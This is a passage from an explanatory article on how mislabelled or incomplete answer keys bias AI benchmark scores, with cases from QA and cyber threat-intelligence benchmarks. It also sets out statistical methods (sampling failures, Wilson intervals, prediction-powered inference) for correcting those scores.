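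These are shares of the labels, and the share among a model's apparent errors can be larger. Asai and Choi tested a question-answering model called ETC on the NQ questions. It gave an answer to 17 of the 35 questions whose answer the annotators had overlooked, but to only about 12 of the 165 unclear ones. Their error rates imply that it answered about 83 of the re-examined questions in all. Questions with an overlooked answer were 8% of the sample but about a fifth of ETC's apparent errors from answering. Some of those 17 answers were right, but the paper doesn't say how many, so at most about a fifth of these apparent errors were correct answers that the annotators had overlooked.

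Most of ETC's other answers were probably rightly marked as failures. When asked who sang "Angel of My Life", ETC had an article about a different song and answered Billy Joel. The question can be answered from another source, so the "unanswerable" label was false for a model with web access, but ETC's answer was still wrong. An evaluator who corrects such a label also has to add the right answer, because only relabelling the question as answerable would give credit for a guess.

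*Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) reports a similar check on a method that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether a passage answers a question. The researchers read 100 of the method's errors, half from NQ and half from SQuAD, and judged that 26 had the wrong label, 18 of them from NQ. Of the 25 NQ questions that were labeled unanswerable but that the method classified as answerable, 11 (44%) had the wrong label. With so few questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% to 65%. Like the fifth for ETC, the 44% is a share of apparent errors, not of all labels.

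The lower number for SQuAD makes sense because its annotators wrote unanswerable questions on purpose, for instance by changing a name, so they had reason to believe that the paragraph contained no answer. But such questions are artificial. Asai and Choi found that a good model could tell answerable from unanswerable questions 94% of the time on SQuAD, but 82.5% on NQ.

False labels can also reverse the ranking of two models, because they count correct answers as fabrications. Suppose 20% of the "unanswerable" labels in a test are false. Model A correctly answers 90% of the mislabelled questions and fabricates an answer to 5% of the truly unanswerable ones. Model B correctly answers 40% and fabricates 10%. A will seem to fabricate on 22% of the questions (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) and B on 16% (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.1), so B appears more honest even though it fabricates twice as often on the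 truly unanswerable questions. A model that refuses every question would get a perfect score on this part of the test.

Showing annotators more articles helps only up to a point. *XOR QA* (2020), a benchmark of questions whose answers may be in another language, explains that annotators with many articles to read overlook more answers. The benchmark includes only questions for which someone found an answer, because proving that millions of documents don't contain one is difficult. This avoids false "unanswerable" labels, but the benchmark can't test whether models abstain when no answer exists.

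### Threat intelligence from a single source

Security knowledge tests often take their answers from a single report or database entry. *CTIBench* (Alam, Bhusal and colleagues, 2024) tests what models know about cyber threat intelligence, meaning information about attackers, their methods and the weaknesses they exploit. Several of its tasks can have more than one valid answer, but no published study seems to have measured how often this happens.

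GPT-4o wrote most of the multiple-choice questions from web pages, many of them from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques. Each question has four options. People checked about 3,000 questions against their source pages and removed those that had several correct options or couldn't be answered from the page. The final set has 2,500. The paper doesn't report how many questions they removed for each reason, so it's unclear how often the procedure produces a second valid answer.

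Checking against the source page also can't reveal that a different page supports another option. There were 293 questions that all five models in the study got wrong. One of these asks which measure helps to stop attackers from creating or using system services with a lower permission level. The accepted answer is managing privileged accounts, but another option, restricting file and directory permissions, sounds as if it could help too. These 293 questions would be a good place to look for missing answers, although some of them are probably just hard.

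Another task gives a model the description of a software vulnerability and asks which of more than 900 types of weakness underlies it. The only accepted answer is the one in the US National Vulnerability Database. Alam and colleagues suspect that models do worse on the longest descriptions because these can match several weaknesses. They also say that existing practice, which is where the benchmark gets its answers, doesn't classify vulnerabilities accurately at scale. Rejecting correct answers because they are missing from the database would make the models look less capable than they are.

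For the third task, the researchers removed the attackers' names from 50 reports by security companies and asked models who was behind each attack. Many groups have several names, so the researchers collected aliases and accepted any of them. For one report about the group CHRYSENE, GPT-4 answered "OilRig", another name for the same group. Without the alias list, this correct answer would have been marked wrong. A second score also counts groups related to the right one as correct.

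| Model | Correct group | Correct or related group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% | 86% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38% | 74% |
| Llama 3 8B | 28% | 36% |

GPT-3.5 is ahead of Gemini 1.5 in the first column and behind it in the second. The difference between the columns is not a false-miss rate, because a related group is usually still the wrong group. For example, GPT-4 attributed a MuddyWater attack to APT35. The second score allows this because both groups are linked to Iran and use similar methods. GPT-3.5's lead in the first column is only three of the 50 reports.

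Even the strict score relies on one company's opinion of who carried out each attack. Attackers share tools and try to hide their identity, so another company might have named a different group. Comparing the 50 attributions with other companies' attributions would show how often they differ.

One task in *HackerSignal* (2026), a collection of hacker posts and other security texts, is to find the catalogue entry for the vulnerability that a text is about. *HackerSignal* calls its reported recall conservative because a second valid entry counts as wrong. That reasoning covers missing answers but not wrong labels, which can also raise a score. In an audit by two annotators, the recorded label held up in only 174 of 231 cases (75.3%).

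The closest thing to a re-annotation of CTIBench is an automated audit by Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, covers eight cybersecurity benchmarks, including CTIBench, with 48,662 questions in total. They flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the recorded answer, and a program that searches for evidence checked 998 of them. It confirmed 238 label errors (23.8% of those checked) and cleared 653 labels. The 23.8% applies only to flagged questions, and it isn't a false-miss rate because the audit doesn't separate wrong answers from missing ones. This method also can't flag errors that most models share with the answer key.

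Berriche and colleagues also compared CTIBench with its successor, AthenaBench. According to *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), AthenaBench removes duplicates and keeps drawing new tasks from live sources. On two pairs of similar tasks, the benchmarks ranked the same ten models very differently, with τ at 0.29 and 0.24. Ignoring ties, about 16 or 17 of the 45 pairs of models were in opposite order. The researchers attribute this largely to different rules for partial credit and aliases. Rules for accepting answers can therefore greatly affect the ranking, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from valid answers that one benchmark rejected.

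## Estimating the bias of one evaluation from a sample of its failures

The share of false misses varies so much between benchmarks that a developer can't apply the rate from a published audit to another benchmark. But the developer can estimate it without judging every result, by having people check a random sample of the results scored as failures. The share they find valid shows how much too low the score is.

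### Why the sample should be random

Retrieval researchers first worked out the statistics for average precision. In 2006, Yilmaz and Aslam, in *Inferred AP*, described average precision as the average outcome of a random experiment:

1. Pick one of a topic's relevant documents at random and find its rank, *k*, in the system's results. If the system didn't return it, the outcome is 0.
2. Otherwise, pick a rank at random from 1 to *k*.
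3. The outcome is 1 if the document at that rank is relevant and 0 if it isn't.

The average outcome of an experiment can be estimated from a sample, so assessors need to judge only a random part of the pool. For each relevant document in the sample, inferred average precision (infAP) estimates the precision at its rank as

(1 + *d* · *r*/*j*) / *k*

Here *d* is the number of pooled documents above rank *k*, *j* is how many of those the assessors judged, and *r* is how many they found relevant. Suppose a relevant document is at rank 5, all four documents above it are in the pool, and assessors judged two of them and found one relevant. The estimate is then that half of the four are relevant, which gives a precision of (1 + 4 × 1/2)/5 = 0.6. The score for a topic is the average of these estimates, with 0 for relevant documents that the system didn't return. A small constant added to the counts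 avoids dividing by zero when assessors judged no documents above rank *k*. With complete judgments, infAP equals average precision.

Yilmaz and Aslam tested the measure on TREC-8 by keeping a random subset of the judgments. The table compares it with bpref-10 on two criteria: the typical (root mean square) distance from the true mean average precision, and agreement with the true ranking.

| Judgments kept | Typical error, infAP | Typical error, bpref-10 | τ, infAP | τ, bpref-10 |
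|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.027 | 0.148 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5% | 0.046 | 0.197 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

Bpref and infAP rank systems about equally well, but infAP comes much closer to the true average precision. The second comparison is a little unfair because bpref was not designed to estimate average precision.

With the same number of judgments, pooling the top documents of each ranking gives less accurate estimates than random sampling. Aslam, Pavlu and Yilmaz (2005), in *A Sampling Technique for Efficiently Estimating Measures of Query Retrieval Performance*, compared the two on TREC-8 with about 494 judgments per topic. Pooling the top 20 documents of every run gave a typical error of 0.036 in mean average precision, while a random sample gave 0.004.

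The top results are more likely to be relevant than those further down, so they are poor evidence of how many relevant documents the lower ranks contain. A random sample includes documents from all ranks. Documents can have different chances of selection, as long as the analyst knows each one's chance. Aslam and colleagues sampled highly ranked documents more often and then weighted the judgments to compensate. In a simple version of this weighting, a document with a one in ten chance of selection counts as ten documents. Weighting can't correct for a shallow pool, because the lower-ranked documents have no chance of selection.

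Inferred average precision can't be computed from the labels of a back-generated set, because the one known relevant passage wasn't drawn at random. But a random sample of failures is enough to estimate the bias of a hit rate.

### Checking a sample of failures

1. Run all the systems and save their results. Write down what counts as a valid passage, for instance that it must support the reference answer without help from other passages.
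2. For each system, list the questions that scored as failures and draw a random sample of the same size. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 human labels per system and treats 15 as the minimum.
3. Mix the samples together and remove the systems' names and the gold labels. Adding some scored successes keeps the judges from assuming that everything they see is a failure.
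4. Have people judge every returned passage for the sampled questions. A question is a false miss if at least one of its passages is valid.
5. Correct each system's score and calculate an interval.

If *S* is the reported hit rate and people find *x* false misses among *n* checked failures, then

corrected score = *S* + (1 − *S*) · *x*/*n*

Suppose system C answers 350 of 500 questions correctly according to the gold labels, a score of 70%. People check 60 of its 150 failures and find that 15 of them, a quarter, are valid answers. At that rate, about 37.5 of the 150 failures are probably false misses, which would raise the score to 77.5%.

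The *Wilson interval* is a standard way to express the uncertainty of a share estimated from a small sample, and Arawjo recommends it for single results that are either right or wrong. With *v* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

(*v* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* · √(*v*(1 − *v*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 15 out of 60, the limits are 15.8% and 37.2%. Putting these into the formula for the corrected score gives an interval from 74.7% to 81.2%, so the reported 70% is too low.

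This interval is slightly too wide because it doesn't account for people having checked 60 of only 150 failures. The *finite-population correction* does this and would narrow the interval by about a fifth. Checking all 150 would leave no sampling error for these 500 questions. A developer who wants to know how C would do on other questions of the same kind also has to allow for chance in the choice of the 500, which widens the interval to about 73% to 82%. Neither interval accounts for mistakes by the judges.

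The same procedure works for software patches and written answers, although an expert may need an hour to check a patch and only a minute to check a passage.

### Checking scored successes as well

Reviewing only the failures can raise a system's score but not lower it. But the score should go down if some gold passages don't answer their questions, because the system gets credit for returning them. In the audit of long PDF files, 5.5% of the questions in one sample had wrong gold pages.

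People should therefore also check a random sample of successes. If *w* is the share in which none of the returned passages is valid, then

corrected score = *S* · (1 − *w*) + (1 − *S*) · *v*

Suppose people check 50 of C's 350 successes and find that 2 are wrong (4%). The correction subtracts 2.8 points, so the score falls from 77.5% to 74.7%. But with only 2 errors in 50, the amount to subtract could range from 0.8 to 9.4 points. Allowing for the uncertainty in both samples gives an interval of about 67.5% to 78.9%.

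Most of that uncertainty comes from the successes, even though errors are rarer there, because C has more than twice as many successes as failures. Errors among the successes matter more as a system's score rises. For a system at 95%, correcting a 4% error rate among the successes lowers the score by 3.8 points, while finding that half of the failures are valid raises it by only 2.5.

### Comparing two systems

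Suppose system D scores 65% on the same questions, so it has 175 failures. People check 60 of them and find that 30 are valid answers. Correcting only the failures gives D a score of 65 + 35 × 0.5 = 82.5%, which moves it from 5 points behind C to 5 points ahead.

To find out whether chance could explain the change, the developer needs an interval for the difference. The margin is

1.96 · √((1 − *S*<sub>C</sub>)² · *v*<sub>C</sub>(1 − *v*<sub>C</sub>)/*n*<sub>C</sub> + (1 − *S*<sub>D</sub>)² · *v*<sub>D</sub>(1 − *v*<sub>D</sub>)/*n*<sub>D</sub>)

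or 5.5 points, which gives an interval from −0.5 to 10.5. The finite-population correction multiplies each of the two terms under the root by the share of failures that nobody checked. It reduces the margin to 4.4 points and the interval to between 0.6 and 9.4. On these 500 questions, D is probably the better system, but only just beyond what chance could produce.

The two terms under the root are added, so a very small sample from either system makes the comparison unreliable, however large the other sample is. If people had checked 110 of C's failures and only 10 of D's, the total would be the same, but the margin would be 10.6 points instead of 4.4. Equal samples are close to the best split when the systems have similar scores.

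Developers also have to fix the sample sizes in advance. The formulas above don't allow them to look at the first results and then check more failures of whichever system seems to be losing. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most methods in this area assume that sampling doesn't depend on earlier judgments. Some newer methods allow it to.

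Alternatively, the developer can draw questions at random and have people judge both systems' results on each. Arawjo recommends this for paired tests, in which a question's difficulty affects both systems and largely cancels out. However, people then spend much of their time on questions both systems got right.

### Combining human checks with an LLM judge

A language model could judge all 150 of C's failures, but its mistakes would affect the score. *Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, uses the human-judged sample to estimate that effect and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed PPI in *Prediction-Powered Inference* for scientists who have many machine predictions but few real measurements. For an average, it is the same as the difference estimator used in survey sampling.

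Applied to the failures of one system, the estimated share of false misses is

*v* + λ · (*g*<sub>all</sub> − *g*<sub>checked</sub>)

where *v* is the share that people accepted, *g*<sub>all</sub> is the share of all failures that the model accepted, and *g*<sub>checked</sub> is the share it accepted among those that people also checked. The original method sets λ to 1.

Suppose the model accepts 48 of C's 150 failures (32%). Of the 60 failures that people checked, the model accepts 20. People accepted 14 of those 20 and one that the model rejected, for a total of 15. The model's acceptance rate is therefore too high by 5 in 60, or 8.3 percentage points. Subtracting this from 32% leaves 23.7%, which gives C a corrected score of 77.1%.

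The score hardly changes but becomes more precise. People and the model disagree on only 7 of the 60 questions, so the difference between their labels varies less than the human labels do. The margin (without the finite-population correction) falls from about 3.3 to 2.5 points.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a way to choose λ from the data. A λ of 0 ignores the model, which is best when its judgments are useless. In the example, the best value is about 0.68. Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

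*n* / (1 − ρ² · (1 − *n*/*N*))

Here *N* is the number of failures and ρ is the correlation between the model's judgments and people's. In the example, ρ² is 0.54, so 60 human checks combined with the model's judgments are about as informative as 89 human checks alone. Arawjo advises aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and not using the model if ρ² is below 0.2.

Tests on real data show gains of similar size. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated the precision of a product search's top four results. With 30 human-labelled queries, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, about as much as 19 more human-labelled queries would have. Judging only 3,000 queries worked almost as well, so the additional LLM judgments added little.

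Divekar also used the method to rank three versions of a live search system with 100 human labels. A test on real customers confirmed the order, while the model's uncorrected judgments couldn't separate the versions. This is encouraging, but a random guess would get the order right one time in six.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) showed in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that no such correction can more than halve the number of human labels needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. This limit may matter less for search systems, since checking a passage against a known answer is usually easier than finding it. It matters more for a new frontier model when no stronger model exists to judge it.

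A judge that agrees closely with people can still need correction. Arawjo simulated a judge that scores long texts too highly and used it to compare two versions of a tool that gives people feedback on practice job interviews. The judge agreed closely with human ratings (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but its scores showed no difference between the versions because the better one wrote shorter feedback. Correcting the scores with 15 human labels per version showed that the better version led by 1.43 points out of 25, close to the true 1.5. Using the same labels to improve the judge's prompt would make the judge's errors look smaller than they are.

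### Checking only one system

Developers have the most reason to check their own system's failures. If people had checked only D's failures, its score would have risen to 82.5% while C's stayed at 70%, making D's lead appear to be 12.5 points instead of 5. Applying C's rate to both systems would also be wrong, because counting a quarter of D's failures as valid would raise its score only to 73.75%, still behind C.

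The same problem arises when a developer measures an LLM judge's error rates on one system and uses them for another. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction that makes this possible. If the judge accepts a share *s* of the right results and a share *f* of the wrong ones, and accepts a share *p* overall, then

true share = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

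The formula is valid for a new system if the judge's error rates, *s* and *f*, are the same for that system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested what happens when they aren't. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice biology questions. Mistral Large judged their reasoning without seeing the final answers, and the benchmark's answer key supplied the correct labels.

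| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma 3, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key (true lead) | +4.8 | – |
| Judge without correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error rates measured on Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| PPI++, the same number of labels split between both models | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting Gemma's score with Qwen's labels alone made it much less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. The formula treated Gemma's low acceptance rate as a sign of wrong answers and reduced Gemma's score from 69.9% to 24.4%, although Gemma's true accuracy was 76.6%.

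PPI++ with labels from both models identified the better model for the same number of labels, but it overestimated the lead, and its interval did not include the true value. The judge was barely better than chance at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and Fiedler advises treating every estimate with caution when a judge is that poor.

### What to report

Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. To judge how much missing labels affect a score, a reader needs at least the following information, filled in here for system C.

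| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Version of the gold set | 1.0, one passage per question |
| Reported score | 70% (350 of 500 questions, first five results) |
| Share of results judged | 14% before the check, 34% after it |
| What people checked | 60 of 150 failures and 50 of 350 successes, drawn at random |
| Who judged | Two engineers who didn't know which system had returned the results |
| Corrected score | 74.7%, with a 95% interval of 67.5% to 78.9% for these 500 questions |

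The 14% comes from the 350 gold passages among C's 2,500 results. If two people judged the results, the report should also state how often they agreed. If a language model judged some of the results, the report should give the exact model, the prompt and, as Fiedler recommends, the judge's error rates for each system. The model's judgments can vary even when nothing has changed. When Nelson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge the same passages twice, it repeated its grade in 93% to 96% of cases on three benchmarks.

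The version of the gold set matters because developers will want to add the valid passages they find. Adding those from C's 15 false misses raises its score to 73% and leaves 135 failures. Applying the 25% rate to all 135 would give 79.75%, which is too high because people have already checked 45 of them and confirmed that they are real failures. Applying the rate only to the 90 unchecked failures gives 77.5%, the same estimate as before the passages were added. The new passages come only from systems that people checked, so a system that arrives later needs its own sample of failures, even under the new version.
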